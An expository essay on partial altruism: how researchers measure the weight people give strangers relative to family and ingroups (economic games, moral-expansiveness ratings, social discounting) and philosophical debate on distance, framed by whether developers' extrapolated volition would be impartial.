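# Partial Altruism: How Much People Weigh Strangers Against Their Own, and How Impartial AI Developers Would Be

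## What it means to weigh one person's welfare against another's

Partial altruism is caring about other people, but about some more than others. Someone can wish everybody well and still do more for a sister than for a neighbour, and more for a neighbour than for a foreigner. Psychologists and economists measure the difference in concern with questionnaires and money games, and infer it from what people and governments give away. The size of the difference also bears on whether an AI would serve everyone else well if it did what its developers would want after learning and reflecting more, even if those developers care about everyone.

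### Extrapolated volition

A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want if they knew more, had weighed more arguments and understood themselves better. Yudkowsky (2004) explained the idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an essay for what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In his example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In a plain sense Fred wants box B, because he would have asked for it if he had known where the diamond was. Harder cases involve self-knowledge. Fred says that Steve must die because Steve hurts people, but his real reason is that he hates Steve, and he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he saw his own motives, he would drop the plan to kill Steve.

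Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work on how to make AI pursue the right goals, lists three directions in which to extrapolate a person's volition: knowing more facts, considering more arguments, and understanding oneself better, with somewhat more self-control. The extrapolation base is the set of people whose extrapolated volition the AI would follow. Yudkowsky wanted it to include all living humans and thought programmers deserved no larger vote than anyone else. Arbital also discusses a base that includes only the people who contributed to the project, which the question above assumes. The procedure starts from the concern for others that the developers already have and changes it only where facts, arguments or self-knowledge would, so nothing in it makes them care about everyone equally.

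### Terms for caring more about some people

After a storm, a baker named Ana has twenty loaves. People on her own street and on a street across the river need bread equally badly, and she can reach both streets with the same effort.

Ana acts altruistically if she gives away loaves she could have sold, because she bears a cost and someone else benefits. Her altruism weight on a person is how much that person's welfare counts in her decisions. She shows partiality if she gives her neighbours more weight because they are her neighbours. The people on her street are then her ingroup, meaning the people she counts as belonging with her, and those on the street across the river are an outgroup.

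Ingroup favouritism means treating one's own group better than outsiders. Ana favours her ingroup if she sends fourteen loaves to her own street and six across the river, even if nobody across the river ends up worse off than before. Partiality and favouritism usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. Ana might favour her street only because she expects its residents to buy from her next week, without weighing anybody's hunger. She might also care more about her neighbours but divide the bread evenly because the whole town is watching.

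Universalism means giving strangers the same weight as members of one's own groups, so Ana would give ten loaves to each street. It does not require her to be generous. If she sells eighteen loaves and gives one to each street, she is as universalist as if she had given away all twenty.

"Parochial altruism" has a strict sense and a loose one. The strict sense comes from evolutionary theory. *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) defines altruism as making oneself worse off to benefit fellow group members, parochialism as hostility toward people outside the group, and parochial altruism as the combination. In its simulations, each individual is either altruistic or not, and either parochial or tolerant. Only the parochial altruists fight. Parochial non-altruists are also hostile to outsiders, but they will not risk death for their group. *Parochial altruism*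 (Yamagishi and Mifune, 2016) adds the condition that the person who helps the group and attacks outsiders expects nothing in return. Ana would be a parochial altruist in this sense if she spent the night blocking the bridge, at some risk to herself, so that a relief truck had to unload everything on her side.

"Parochial altruism" is often used more loosely. Everett, Faber and colleagues (2015), in *Economic games and social neuroscience methods can help elucidate the psychology*, include rejecting and derogating outsiders as well as harming them, and *Do we harm others even if we don't need to?* describes the phrase as "a catch-all term". In the loosest sense, it covers any altruism limited to one's own group, so Ana would be a parochial altruist just for giving all twenty loaves to her own street. The people across the river would then receive nothing from her, whereas in the strict case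 they lose a truckload of food.

### The altruism weight as a formula

Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025), in *Universalism*, who surveyed about 64,000 people in 60 countries, write down a person's concern for others as follows:

U_i = u(x_i) + Σ α_ij u(x_j), where the sum runs over every person j other than i

Here i is the person who decides, j is each other person in turn, and x_i and x_j are what they consume. The function u turns consumption into welfare, and it is concave, meaning that each further dollar adds less welfare than the one before. α_ij is the altruism weight that i puts on j, and Σ adds up the weighted welfare of all the others. Person i tries to maximize the total, U_i.

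A weight of 1 means that person i counts j's welfare as much as their own. A weight of 0 means that i doesn't count j's welfare at all, and a negative weight means that i would give something up to make j worse off. The relative weight is the weight on a more distant person divided by the weight on a closer one, written α_iS/α_iG, where S is a stranger and G is a member of i's own group. A relative weight of 1 is universalism between those two people.

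The formula separates how much a person gives in total from how they divide it. Suppose that u is the natural logarithm, a common choice, and that Bruno can share $1,000 among himself, a friend and a stranger. He puts a weight of 1 on himself, 0.5 on the friend and 0.3 on the stranger. His best shares are proportional to these weights, so he keeps about $556 and gives the friend $278 and the stranger $167. Carla also puts a weight of 1 on herself, but only 0.05 on the friend and 0.03 on the stranger, so she keeps $926 and gives them $46 and $28. Bruno gives away six times as much as Carla, but both give the stranger 60 cents for every dollar they give the friend, because both weigh the stranger 0.6 times as much as the friend.

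This causes a problem for experiments in which people divide money between themselves and somebody else. Someone who keeps everything gives nothing to either a friend or a stranger, and so looks even-handed. Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* by using two sets of choices. In one, people traded their own payoff against an ingroup member's. In the other, their own payoff was fixed at zero and they traded an ingroup member's payoff against an outgroup member's.

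Böhm and colleagues sorted 2,156 observations by both measures across five studies, whose participants included German students and football fans. About 43% were prosocial and universalist, 29% self-interested and mildly parochial, 14% prosocial and mildly parochial, and 8% self-interested and universalist. Within these four groups, roughly four in five of the self-interested observations showed a tilt toward the ingroup, compared with one in four of the prosocial ones. The two measures were correlated (0.54 among the students when first tested, 0.46 among the football fans), which suggests that generous people also tend to be more even-handed, though there are many exceptions. The samples were small and often made up of people from rival groups, and some people were counted more than once, so the percentages should not be read as estimates for humanity as a whole.

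Böhm and colleagues also distinguish three cases by the weight a person puts on outsiders' welfare. They call a positive weight outgroup love, a weight of zero outgroup neglect and a negative weight outgroup hate. Outsiders given even a small positive weight still gain something whenever a powerful person has enough to share, while those given a negative weight have reason to fear that person's power.

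### From a split of money to a relative weight

Cappelen and colleagues inferred relative weights from hypothetical choices that interviewers put to respondents. Respondents imagined that they had earned $1,000 but had to give all of it to two other people, who had the same standard of living. One version asked how much they would give to a friend if the rest went to a random stranger from the same country. Other versions replaced the friend with a relative, a neighbour, or someone of the same religion or ethnic background. The last question asked them to divide the money between a compatriot and a person from anywhere in the world.

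Each condition removes something from the problem. Respondents keep nothing, so their own consumption is the same whatever they choose and the term u(x_i) drops out. The recipients are equally well off, so neither has a claim from greater need. What is left to maximise is:

α_iG u(x_G) + α_iS u(x_S), with x_G + x_S = 1,000

Now move one dollar from the stranger to the friend. The friend's welfare rises by u′(x_G), the value of one more dollar at that point, and the respondent counts this gain at α_iG. The stranger's welfare falls by u′(x_S), which the respondent counts at α_iS. If the gain were larger than the loss, the respondent would go on moving dollars; if it were smaller, the respondent would move them back. At the preferred split the two are equal, and so:

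α_iS / α_iG = u′(x_G) / u′(x_S)

Multiplying both weights by ten leaves the left side unchanged, so Bruno and Carla would answer this question identically. The split does not indicate how altruistic someone is overall.

With logarithmic welfare, u′(x) is 1/x, and the relative weight is x_S/x_G. A respondent who gives $625 to the friend and $375 to the stranger has a relative weight of 375/625, or 0.6. An even split implies a weight of 1, and giving everything to the friend implies a weight of 0.

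The logarithm is only one possible curve. A more general family has u′(x) = x^(−γ), where γ (gamma) sets how fast extra dollars lose their value, and γ = 1 is the logarithm. The relative weight becomes (x_S/x_G)^γ, and the same split then stands for quite different degrees of concern:

| Friend / stranger | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 / $500 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $625 / $375 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
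| $750 / $250 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| $900 / $100 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

When extra dollars lose value quickly, the stranger's first few hundred dollars do far more good than the friend's last few hundred, and only a strongly partial person would give that money to the friend instead. When they lose value slowly, a slight preference is enough to tilt the split. The choice of γ, which sets how quickly extra dollars lose value, therefore changes the estimated weight on the stranger, and γ can't be inferred from the split alone. The choice doesn't change who ranks as more partial, because a more lopsided split always means a lower weight.

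The 0.6 also assumes that the recipients have nothing but the gift, and this second assumption may matter more than the first. Suppose instead that both already live on $20,000 a year and that the respondent takes this into account. With logarithmic welfare, the $625/$375 split then gives a relative weight of 20,375/20,625, or about 0.99, and anybody with a weight under about 0.95 would give the friend the whole $1,000. People who choose an uneven split are probably thinking about the gift alone. The 0.6 is therefore a good way to compare people, but an unreliable estimate of how much of a stranger's welfare somebody would trade for a friend's.

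Outside a survey, recipients are rarely equally well off, and the same reasoning then gives a revealed weight, which is the relative weight that would make an observed gift or policy the best choice for whoever made it. Suppose a donor gives a dollar to a compatriot living on $40,000 a year instead of a foreigner living on $1,000. With logarithmic welfare, the dollar would raise the foreigner's welfare forty times as much. The gift is therefore the donor's best choice only if the foreigner's relative weight is at most 1/40, or 0.025. With γ = 0.5, the maximum is about 0.16.

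### Ratings, experiments, gifts and policies

Researchers have four kinds of evidence about these weights. The easiest to collect is ratings, in which people say how much concern they feel for relatives, foreigners or animals. People can easily claim to care about everyone, because a high rating for one group requires no sacrifice from them and takes nothing from the other groups. Cappelen and colleagues worry about such virtue signalling even in their question about money, where giving the stranger more means giving the friend less.

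People's choices in experiments depend partly on what they believe about the recipients. Someone who thinks their friends are better people than the average stranger may give the friends more without being more partial than others are. To test this, Cappelen and colleagues told some respondents to assume that both recipients were equally good people, and the answers hardly changed. They conclude that the splits reflect preferences or a sense of obligation. This distinction matters somewhat for extrapolated volition, because more knowledge would correct a mistaken belief about who deserves help but need not weaken a conviction that one owes more to one's friends.

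Gifts involve real money or effort, but they also depend on opportunity. People can only help the strangers they come across, and they may give to a local charity because it asked, or because they trust it to spend the money well. The donor in the example above may never have heard how far a dollar goes abroad, in which case a revealed weight of 0.025 would partly reflect that ignorance.

Policies involve the largest sums, but they are the hardest to link to how much any person cares about others. A government may send aid to win an ally or a trade deal, so a generous aid budget can overstate how much its voters care about foreigners. It may also cut aid that most voters would have kept, because a minority felt more strongly about cutting it.

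## How wide people's moral circles are

A person's moral circle is the set of beings they think deserve moral concern, and how much concern each deserves. The philosopher Peter Singer popularized the image in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). *Centripetal and centrifugal forces in the moral circle* (Graham, Waytz et al., 2017) traces it to the Irish historian W. E. H. Lecky, who wrote in 1869 that benevolence extends first to the family, then to a class, a nation, a coalition of nations, all humanity and finally animals. Singer argues that humans evolved to help their kin and tribe, and later reasoned their way to helping strangers and other animals.

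Psychologists have found that moral circles don't always widen steadily. Graham and colleagues argue that everyone feels opposing pulls toward favoring those close to them and toward treating everyone alike, and that both appear very early. Three-year-olds give more to siblings and friends than to strangers, but one-year-olds already help strangers who have nothing to offer them. Marshall, Wilks and colleagues point out in *When development constricts our moral circle* (2025) that younger children have wider circles than older ones in several domains.

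### From a boundary to degrees of concern

In Singer's moral circle, every being is either inside or outside. Some early questionnaires worked the same way, asking participants to circle the entities on a list that they included or cross out those they excluded. A woman who would give up her career to nurse her father, and would also sign a petition for prisoners abroad, would circle both, as would someone who cared about them equally.

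In *Moral expansiveness*, Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016) built a scale that measures how many kinds of being a person cares about and how much they care about each. Participants place 30 entities in four zones drawn as nested circles. An entity in the inner circle scores three points, meaning the participant accepts a moral obligation and personal responsibility for its welfare. An entity in the outer circle scores two, for much less obligation, and one in the fringes scores one, for minimal concern without any obligation. Entities outside the moral boundary score zero because the participant would find concern for them extreme or nonsensical. Total scores range from 0 to 90, and 117 Americans in the first study averaged 44.

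In 2018 Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues, in *Moral expansiveness short form*, cut the list to ten entities, one from each of the original categories. They also gave the full list to about half of a sample of 518 Americans, who rated the categories as follows:

| Category | Entities | Mean rating (0–3) |
|---|---|---|
| Family and friends | family member, close friend, partner | 2.90 |
| Ingroup | fellow citizen, neighbour, co-worker | 2.06 |
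| Revered people | charity worker, national leader, soldier | 1.90 |
| Marginalized people | person with an intellectual disability, LGBT+ person, refugee | 1.79 |
| Outgroup | foreign citizen, person of another religion, supporter of the opposing party | 1.54 |
| Environment | old-growth forest, coral reef, national park | 1.36 |
| High-sentience animals | dolphin, chimpanzee, cow | 1.30 |
| Low-sentience animals | fish, chicken, bee | 1.16 |
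| Plants | apple tree, rose bush, redwood | 1.05 |
| Villains | murderer, terrorist, child molester | 0.46 |

Ratings fell more between family and fellow citizens than between fellow citizens and the outgroup. The average outgroup rating, 1.54, was closer to the rating for forests and reefs than to the rating for fellow citizens. But the outgroup category includes political opponents as well as foreigners, so this average doesn't measure concern for foreigners alone.

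People with the same total score can have very different moral circles. Someone who puts 15 entities in the inner circle and 15 outside the boundary scores 45, and so does someone who puts 15 in the outer circle and 15 on the fringes.

### Sacrifice and volunteering

Crimston and colleagues tested whether the score predicts willingness to make sacrifices after accounting for other traits, including empathy, moral identity (how much being a moral person matters to someone's self-image) and identification with all humanity. In a sample of 119 Americans, high scorers were more willing to put global problems ahead of national ones, donate a kidney to people outside their family and give part of an imagined inheritance to environmental charities.

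In three further samples, of 289, 91 and 87 people, participants imagined a dictator who would wipe out a group unless somebody volunteered to die in its place. They said how many members would have to be at risk before they would volunteer. The groups included people from their home town, people from Africa, chimpanzees, ants and coral reefs. Higher scores predicted greater willingness to volunteer in all three samples. In the largest, after the researchers controlled for 17 other measures, people one standard deviation higher on the scale were about 0.16 standard deviations more willing to die.

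This question comes close to measuring an altruism weight. Someone who would die for 100 Africans but not for 99 gives each of those lives about a hundredth of the weight of their own. But the answer options switch from numbers to percentages partway up the scale, and a tenth of a home town is far fewer people than a tenth of Africa, so the answers can't show how much less respondents valued an African's life than a neighbour's.

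The only test of actual behaviour involved 89 Australian psychology students, who could write in support of legal personhood for Tommy, a captive chimpanzee. Each extra point on the scale raised the odds of writing by about 6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0% to 11%. Crimston and colleagues call this volunteering, but it took only a few minutes. The scale also has an item on chimpanzees, so the result is weak evidence about sacrifices for human strangers. *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* provides some evidence closer to that question, as two groups of unusually altruistic people scored higher than a comparison group. High scorers also tended to endorse helping people regardless of closeness or familiarity.

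### Thirty-six countries

Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues (2022), in *Moral Expansiveness Around the World*, gave the 30-item scale to 6,665 people recruited through universities in 36 countries. The average score was 46, near the middle of the scale. Only about 4% of the variation was between countries, so nationality is a poor predictor of how wide a person's moral circle is. The sample may understate the differences between countries, because students in different countries may be more alike than the wider populations are. Participants averaged under 22 years old and came disproportionately from richer countries.

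Kirkland and colleagues expected economic inequality to shrink moral circles by eroding trust in people in general. Within countries, people who agreed more strongly that they "completely trust most other people" had slightly wider circles (a coefficient of 0.88 on the 90-point scale). People who saw a large gap between rich and poor had slightly narrower ones. But countries with more trusting respondents did not have higher average scores. A country's Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income or wealth inequality, did not predict its average score either. The estimate pointed toward wider circles in more unequal countries, but its confidence interval (−0.70 to 2.86) included zero.

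The link with trust may arise because trusting strangers makes it easier to care about them, or because caring about them makes people more inclined to trust them. Kirkland and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart because they measured everything in a single survey.

### Ideology and the heatmap

In the 2018 sample, conservatives scored somewhat lower on the full scale, with correlations of −0.25 for economic conservatism and −0.18 for social conservatism. On the ten-item version, both correlations were too weak to distinguish from zero. Crimston and colleagues think this is because the shorter version leaves out entities that divide people politically, such as refugees, terrorists and national leaders.

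*Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle* (Waytz, Iyer and colleagues, 2019) reports seven studies comparing liberals and conservatives. The largest samples were visitors to a research website, about three quarters of them liberal. The two groups differed almost entirely in their attitudes to people beyond their families. Conservatives valued national security much more (a correlation of 0.46) and identified less with all humanity (−0.34), but expressed only slightly more love for their families (0.065).

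The heatmap comes from a much smaller study of 131 Americans, who saw 16 nested rings. Ring 1 was their immediate family, ring 7 everyone in their country, ring 9 all people on all continents, and ring 16 all things in existence. Participants clicked on the ring that marked the extent of their moral circle, and Waytz and colleagues drew the heatmaps from these clicks. In another task, participants divided 100 "moral units" among the rings, on the understanding that units for one ring did not also go to the rings inside it. More conservative participants gave a larger share to humans as opposed to animals, plants and things (a correlation of 0.32).

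According to the instructions quoted by a blogger who re-analysed the data in *moral circles* (2024), the number a participant chose "includes the numbers below it as well." A liberal who clicked on ring 14, all living things in the universe, was therefore also including family, friends and compatriots. The bright patch on the liberal map shows where many liberals drew their outer boundary, but not whom they cared for most.

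According to *Moral Circles Heatmap*, an entry in the meme encyclopedia Know Your Meme, conservatives began in 2024 to present the maps as proof that liberals care less about family and friends than about migrants and strangers. *Viral heatmap meme gets it wrong* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the US Department of Homeland Security has used them the same way. The original caption may have encouraged the mistake by describing the maps as "indicating highest moral allocation", as if they showed how people divided the 100 units. The results that Waytz and colleagues report for that task don't support the meme either, because they give only the combined units for all nine human rings and an overall score for how far out the units went, not how many units anybody gave to family.

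The brightest patch on the conservative map is around ring 4, which includes friends but not compatriots. Taken literally, this would mean that these participants were unconcerned about wrongs done to most of their fellow citizens, which is hard to reconcile with the importance conservatives in the larger samples attached to the nation. Some of them probably clicked where their concern became strong rather than where it ended. When people care by degrees and are asked to mark a single boundary, each of them has to decide how much concern is enough to count someone as inside it.

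Dolan describes how Kyle Fiore Law and colleagues tested the meme directly with a nationally representative sample of 1,000 Americans, a pool of 3,201 people from earlier online studies and a new sample of 899. On ratings like those of the Moral Expansiveness Scale, both liberals and conservatives rated the people closest to them highest. The exception was very conservative people in the first sample, who showed no clear gap between ingroups and outgroups, but this did not recur in the new sample. Ideology explained only about 1% to 3% of the variation in concern for distant targets.

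### Two people with the same circle

Suppose Dora and Emil both click on ring 9, so every human being is inside their circles. Each has enough medicine to treat one of two ill people, a friend or a foreign stranger. Dora gives the stranger 0.9 times as much weight as the friend, and Emil gives the stranger 0.1 times as much.

If the medicine would give either patient the same number of extra months of life, Dora and Emil both treat the friend. If it would give the friend one month and the stranger six, Dora treats the stranger, because she counts the stranger's six months as worth 5.4 of the friend's. Emil counts them as worth 0.6 and treats the friend. He would treat the stranger only if the medicine gave the stranger more than ten months, while Dora would do so for a little over one.

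The Moral Expansiveness Scale might not separate them either. Both could put the friend in the inner circle and the stranger in the outer circle, because both feel a much weaker obligation to the stranger. The friend would then get three points and the stranger two, but the points only rank the zones, so two-thirds isn't how much either of them weighs the stranger relative to the friend. If Emil also loves forests and animals, he could even have the higher total.

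The ratings give a rough order of concern and indicate whether a person puts any positive weight on a being at all. But the scale stops at zero, so it can't separate outgroup neglect from outgroup hate. A participant who is indifferent to murderers and one who would pay to see them suffer both put murderers outside the boundary.

### Whether concern is a fixed budget

When people can rate everyone freely, concern for strangers and concern for family tend to rise together, which is evidence against another assumption behind the heatmap meme, that concern for strangers has to come out of concern for family. In the nationally representative sample that Dolan describes, people who gave human outgroups higher ratings also gave their relatives higher ones. In *People Who Identify with All of Humanity Make Less of a Moral*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a positive correlation (0.29) between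 301 Chinese participants' concern for the people closest to them and their concern for people on the fringes. The gap between the two was smaller among participants who identified more with all humanity.

These correlations may partly reflect how people fill in questionnaires. A participant who likes giving high ratings will give them to everyone, and family ratings are already so close to the maximum that they can hardly vary. The correlations are evidence against a strict trade-off in what people feel, but they are not strong evidence that concern can grow without limit.

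People face trade-offs when they have a fixed amount to divide. When Law and colleagues gave participants 100 points, liberals gave more points than conservatives did to plants and future generations and slightly fewer to family and friends, although people across the political spectrum still gave the most to those close to them. Waytz and colleagues had earlier let 263 people hand out as many moral units as they liked. The total did not vary with ideology, and the correlation between conservatism and the share given to humans was only 0.14.

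Both results can hold because the weights in the altruism formula don't have to add up to a fixed sum, even though Bruno has a fixed amount of money to divide. When his weight on the stranger was 0.3, he gave his friend $278 and the stranger $167 of his $1,000. If that weight rises to 0.5, the same as his weight on the friend, he gives each of them $250. The friend gets $28 less, although Bruno cares about her as much as before.

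Most of the stranger's extra $83 comes from Bruno himself, who now keeps $500 instead of $556. Participants dividing 100 points among other beings have no share of their own to cut, so every extra point for a stranger comes from somebody else. The task therefore makes concern for strangers seem to take more from friends and family than it would for someone like Bruno.

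## Distance, social and physical

Dora and Emil had to choose between a friend and a foreign stranger, but the example did not specify where either patient was. The friend could have moved to New Zealand, and the stranger could have lived in the flat upstairs. Social distance is how weakly two people are connected through kinship, friendship or familiarity. Physical distance is the number of kilometres between them. "Distant" can mean either, and the two usually go together, since most people live nearer to their friends than to foreigners.

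Social and physical distance are easy to mistake for each other. Among the Hiwi, who forage in Venezuela, families share food much more readily with relatives than with other families. But Kaplan and Gurven found in 2005 that kinship mattered almost entirely because relatives lived close together and returned each other's gifts.

### The person at number 50

Psychologists measure social distance with a list. Participants imagine the 100 people closest to them, from number 1, who might be a spouse or a child, to number 100, who is almost a stranger. They then choose between money for themselves and money for the person at a certain place on the list. In a typical version, the other person's amount is always $75, while the participant's own amount starts at $85 and falls in steps of $10 to $5. If a participant would take $75 for themselves but would give up $65 so that the other person got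 $75, the researchers record that they would forgo $70, the midpoint. The researchers then repeat the questions for other places on the list.

Almost everybody who has taken the test in a university laboratory gives up less as N rises. This fall in generosity is social discounting. Jones and Rachlin (2006), in *Social Discounting*, found that it follows a hyperbola:

V = v / (1 + kN)

V is the amount a participant will give up for person N, and v is the amount they would give up at a social distance of zero. The discount rate k sets how fast generosity falls as social distance increases. If k were 0, the participant would give up as much for person 100 as for person 1.

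*What Makes You Generous?*, a study of Chinese participants, estimated k at 0.074 for those who grew up in cities and 0.044 for those who grew up in the countryside. Suppose that v is $75 for both groups. For person 10, the city group's divisor is 1 + 0.074 × 10, or 1.74, and $75 divided by 1.74 is about $43. The same calculation for three places on the list gives:

| Recipient | City upbringing (k = 0.074) | Rural upbringing (k = 0.044) |
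|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | $70 | $72 |
| Person 10 | $43 | $52 |
| Person 100 | $9 | $14 |

In the city group, the amount falls by about $3 for each place between person 1 and person 10, but by less than 40 cents for each place between person 10 and person 100. So the curve separates a best friend from a good friend much more sharply than it separates a former colleague from a near stranger. V keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so the curve has no cutoff like the boundary of a moral circle. The list stops at person 100, though, so researchers can place a foreigner whom the participant will never meet only by extending the curve beyond the people they asked about.

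### From discount rates to weights

These choices put the participant's own money at stake, so they can reveal the altruism weight itself, not only a ratio of two weights. Seventy-five dollars is small compared with what most participants own, so if the participant and person N are about equally well off, an extra dollar adds about the same amount to either person's welfare. In that case, a participant who will give up to $70 so that person N gets $75 puts a weight of 70/75, or about 0.93, on person N.

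The weight of person 100 relative to person 1 is the amount for person 100 divided by the amount for person 1. The v cancels, leaving (1 + k)/(1 + 100k), which is about 0.13 for the city group and 0.19 for the rural group.

These figures come from curves fitted to each group's average answers. Averaging the participants' individual discount rates instead gives much higher rates, 0.189 for the city group and 0.110 for the rural group, probably because a few people had very steep curves. Those rates imply relative weights on a near stranger of only about 0.06 and 0.09, roughly half the estimates from the group curves. The rural group discounts less under both methods.

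The weight on person 1 is also hard to interpret. A woman who would give up $85 so that her husband gets $75 may value his welfare more than her own, or she may share a bank account with him and expect to spend some of the money herself. Shared finances inflate the weight on the closest person and make the drop to everybody else look steeper than it is.

Most of these studies use imaginary money. *Real and hypothetical rewards in self-control and social discounting* (Locey, Jones and Rachlin, 2011) compared real with hypothetical rewards and found no significant difference in discount rates. This gives the method some support, but laboratories can seldom afford large real rewards, so nobody knows whether people would discount thousands of real dollars in the same way.

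### Rice in Bangladesh

Researchers have replicated the basic result in several rich countries. *Quantitative Cross-Cultural Similarities and Differences in Social Discounting for Gains and Losses* compared an American sample with earlier German and Japanese ones. The Americans did not differ significantly from the Germans in how steeply they discounted overall. The shape of the curve was less stable. A hyperbola with an extra exponent best fitted the Americans' choices about gains, but a different function better fitted their median choices about sharing a financial loss with person N.

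But these participants represent a narrow range of people. Tiokhin, Hackman and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizability is not optional*, reviewed 21 publications that used a comparable method on 43 groups of participants. Forty of the groups were American, university students or both. The other three were a group of Indian online workers and two groups in Singapore.

Tiokhin and colleagues then ran the experiment with 200 people in rural Bangladesh, 44 in rural Indonesia and 40 American undergraduates. Participants ranked the 20 people they felt closest to outside their household. For each of the people ranked 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20, they made six choices between keeping something and giving that person an amount worth half a day's to a full day's wage. The stakes were rice in Bangladesh and money elsewhere. Participants chose behind a screen, and a lottery picked one of their choices to be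 carried out.

The American students were less generous to socially distant people, as usual. On the study's measure of generosity, they scored 0.71 for the closest person, if that person was unrelated to them and needier than they were, and about 0.41 for person 20. The Indonesians' score fell only from 0.67 to about 0.64, a drop too small to distinguish from zero. Social distance made no difference among the Bangladeshis.

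In all three places, participants gave less to people they considered better off than themselves than to people they considered worse off, and this gap was largest in Indonesia. In the raw data, the Indonesians seemed slightly more generous to people closer to them, but this disappeared once Tiokhin and colleagues accounted for the recipients' need. Participants' explanations fit these results. Most people in every group mentioned need, but the Americans were the only group in which a majority mentioned their relationship with the recipient. In Bangladesh, 15% did.

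The Bangladeshi result is hard to interpret because 160 of the 200 participants gave nothing to anybody, so they look even-handed whatever they feel. Tiokhin and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the participants who gave something, 35 of them in Bangladesh, and still found no social discounting. The Indonesians were generous, which avoids this problem, but every one of them switched back and forth between keeping and giving as the amounts changed, which participants in these tasks are not supposed to do. Their answers might have been careless, but carelessness would probably have hidden the effect of need as well, and that effect still appeared.

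Villagers also told the researchers about norms that could flatten the curve. In Bangladesh, people frown on gifts to someone who doesn't need them, because such gifts suggest that the giver feels superior. In Indonesia, people expect anyone with a windfall to share it and shame those who don't. Under norms like these, people give based more on whether a neighbour is poor than on how much they like the neighbour.

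The main analysis covered only the 20 closest people outside the household, and in a village the 20th may still be a friend or a cousin. The experiment therefore casts doubt on the claim that people everywhere sacrifice more for a best friend than for a good friend, but it doesn't show whether these villagers would give as much to a stranger in another country.

Later work has been slow to address the point. *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns*, a study of unusually altruistic people such as those who donate organs to strangers, describes social discounting as robust across cultures. *Development and Validation of the Social Discounting Task* (2025), which introduces a shorter test, defines social discounting as a hyperbolic decline, so a population whose generosity stayed flat or fell in a straight line with social distance would not count as showing it.

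### The child in the pond

Philosophers have argued more about physical distance. In November 1971, civil war, a cyclone and poverty had made at least nine million people in East Bengal destitute refugees. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and the world had given about £65 million. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, argued that people in rich countries were doing wrong by not giving more. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

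1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do it.
3. People in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering by giving famine relief the money they now spend on things like new clothes they don't need.
4. So they ought to give the money, and it is wrong not to.

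The drowning child example illustrates the second premise. A man walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning. He ought to wade in and save the child, because getting his clothes muddy is insignificant next to the child's death.

Singer also believes a more demanding version of this premise, that we ought to prevent something bad unless doing so means sacrificing something of comparable moral importance. Under this version, a father might have to give up his daughter's music lessons, because they matter, but less than another child's life. The weaker version might let him keep them. Singer thinks the weaker version is enough to condemn how rich countries responded to Bengal.

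Singer argues that any principle of impartiality or equality forbids treating people worse merely because they are far away, so it doesn't matter in itself that the pond is close and Bengal is not. Nearness may make us more likely to help someone, he says, but this doesn't show that we ought to help them rather than someone farther away. He grants that we may know better what a nearby person needs and be better able to provide it, which would be a good reason to help them first. This may once have justified caring more about the poor in one's own town than about famine victims in India. But he argues that fast transport, modern communications and experts on the ground have made a refugee in Bengal almost as easy to help as somebody on the same block.

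Another reply is that only one person is walking past the pond, whereas millions of people could help Bengal. Singer thinks the man's obligation would obviously be no weaker if other people were standing around the pond doing nothing. He also considers the argument that if everybody in similar circumstances gave £5, the refugees would have enough, and since nobody has to give more than others in the same position, each person need give only £5. Singer accepts the premises but points out that the conclusion follows only if the others actually give £5. Since they don't, each further pound still prevents suffering.

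Singer says that it makes no difference whether he can help "a neighbor's child ten yards from me" or a Bengali ten thousand miles away whose name he will never know. The two differ in physical distance, but also in whether he knows their families and whether they belong to his community. Singer's defence covers only physical distance. A reader could accept it and still believe that a neighbour's child has a stronger claim because of that relationship, wherever the child is. This is a claim about social distance, and it needs a separate argument.

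### Unger and Kamm

Peter Unger, in *Living High and Letting Die* (1996), agreed with Singer and tried to explain why so many people don't. In one of his cases, a driver finds an injured stranger on a country road who will lose a leg unless he gets to a hospital. The driver leaves him there because the blood would ruin the leather seats of a vintage car, and repairs would cost over $5,000. In another, somebody receives a letter from UNICEF, knows that $100 would save more than thirty children, and throws the letter away. Most people condemn the driver but not the person who threw away the letter, although helping the children would have cost far less and prevented far more harm.

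Unger thinks the reaction to the letter is a mistake. The injured man's need is conspicuous, while the children's is easy to ignore. Donors also feel that giving is futile when so many other children will still be dying. He argues that neither of these, nor the children's distance from the donor, is a good reason to let the thirty die.

Frances Kamm, a philosopher at Harvard, argues that nearness can matter. In *The new problem of distance in morality*, Kamm (2012) uses "the Standard View" for the usual question of whether we have a stronger duty to help strangers who are physically near just because they are near, if everything else is equal. The driver and the person with the letter differ in far more than distance, so Kamm constructs pairs of cases that are otherwise as alike as possible. In one, she is walking past a pond in a foreign country, she alone sees children drowning in it, and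 she can save one by putting $500 into a machine that will certainly scoop the child out. In the other, the children are in a distant part of the same country, but she alone knows about them and can certainly save one by putting $500 into the same kind of machine.

The two cases match in cost, certainty of rescue, number of possible helpers and the victims' nationality. Kamm concludes that if refusing still seems worse at the nearby pond, nearness strengthens the duty to help. According to the University of Southampton's *Charity Obligations*, she reasons that what is close looms larger from a person's own point of view, that morality permits people to act from that point of view, and that those who do take on strong duties to the people near them.

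Kamm also thinks that measuring only the distance between rescuer and victim is too simple. Someone might be far from a drowning child but have a boat moored beside the child, and she argues that the boat's position can matter too.

Her view has consequences for refugees. Anna Hartford, a philosopher at Stellenbosch University, points out that if nearness strengthens a claim to help, the countries nearest to refugees have the greatest duty to them, even if other countries are better able to help. The view would also give refugees a moral reason, besides the practical ones, to make dangerous journeys to a rich country's border.

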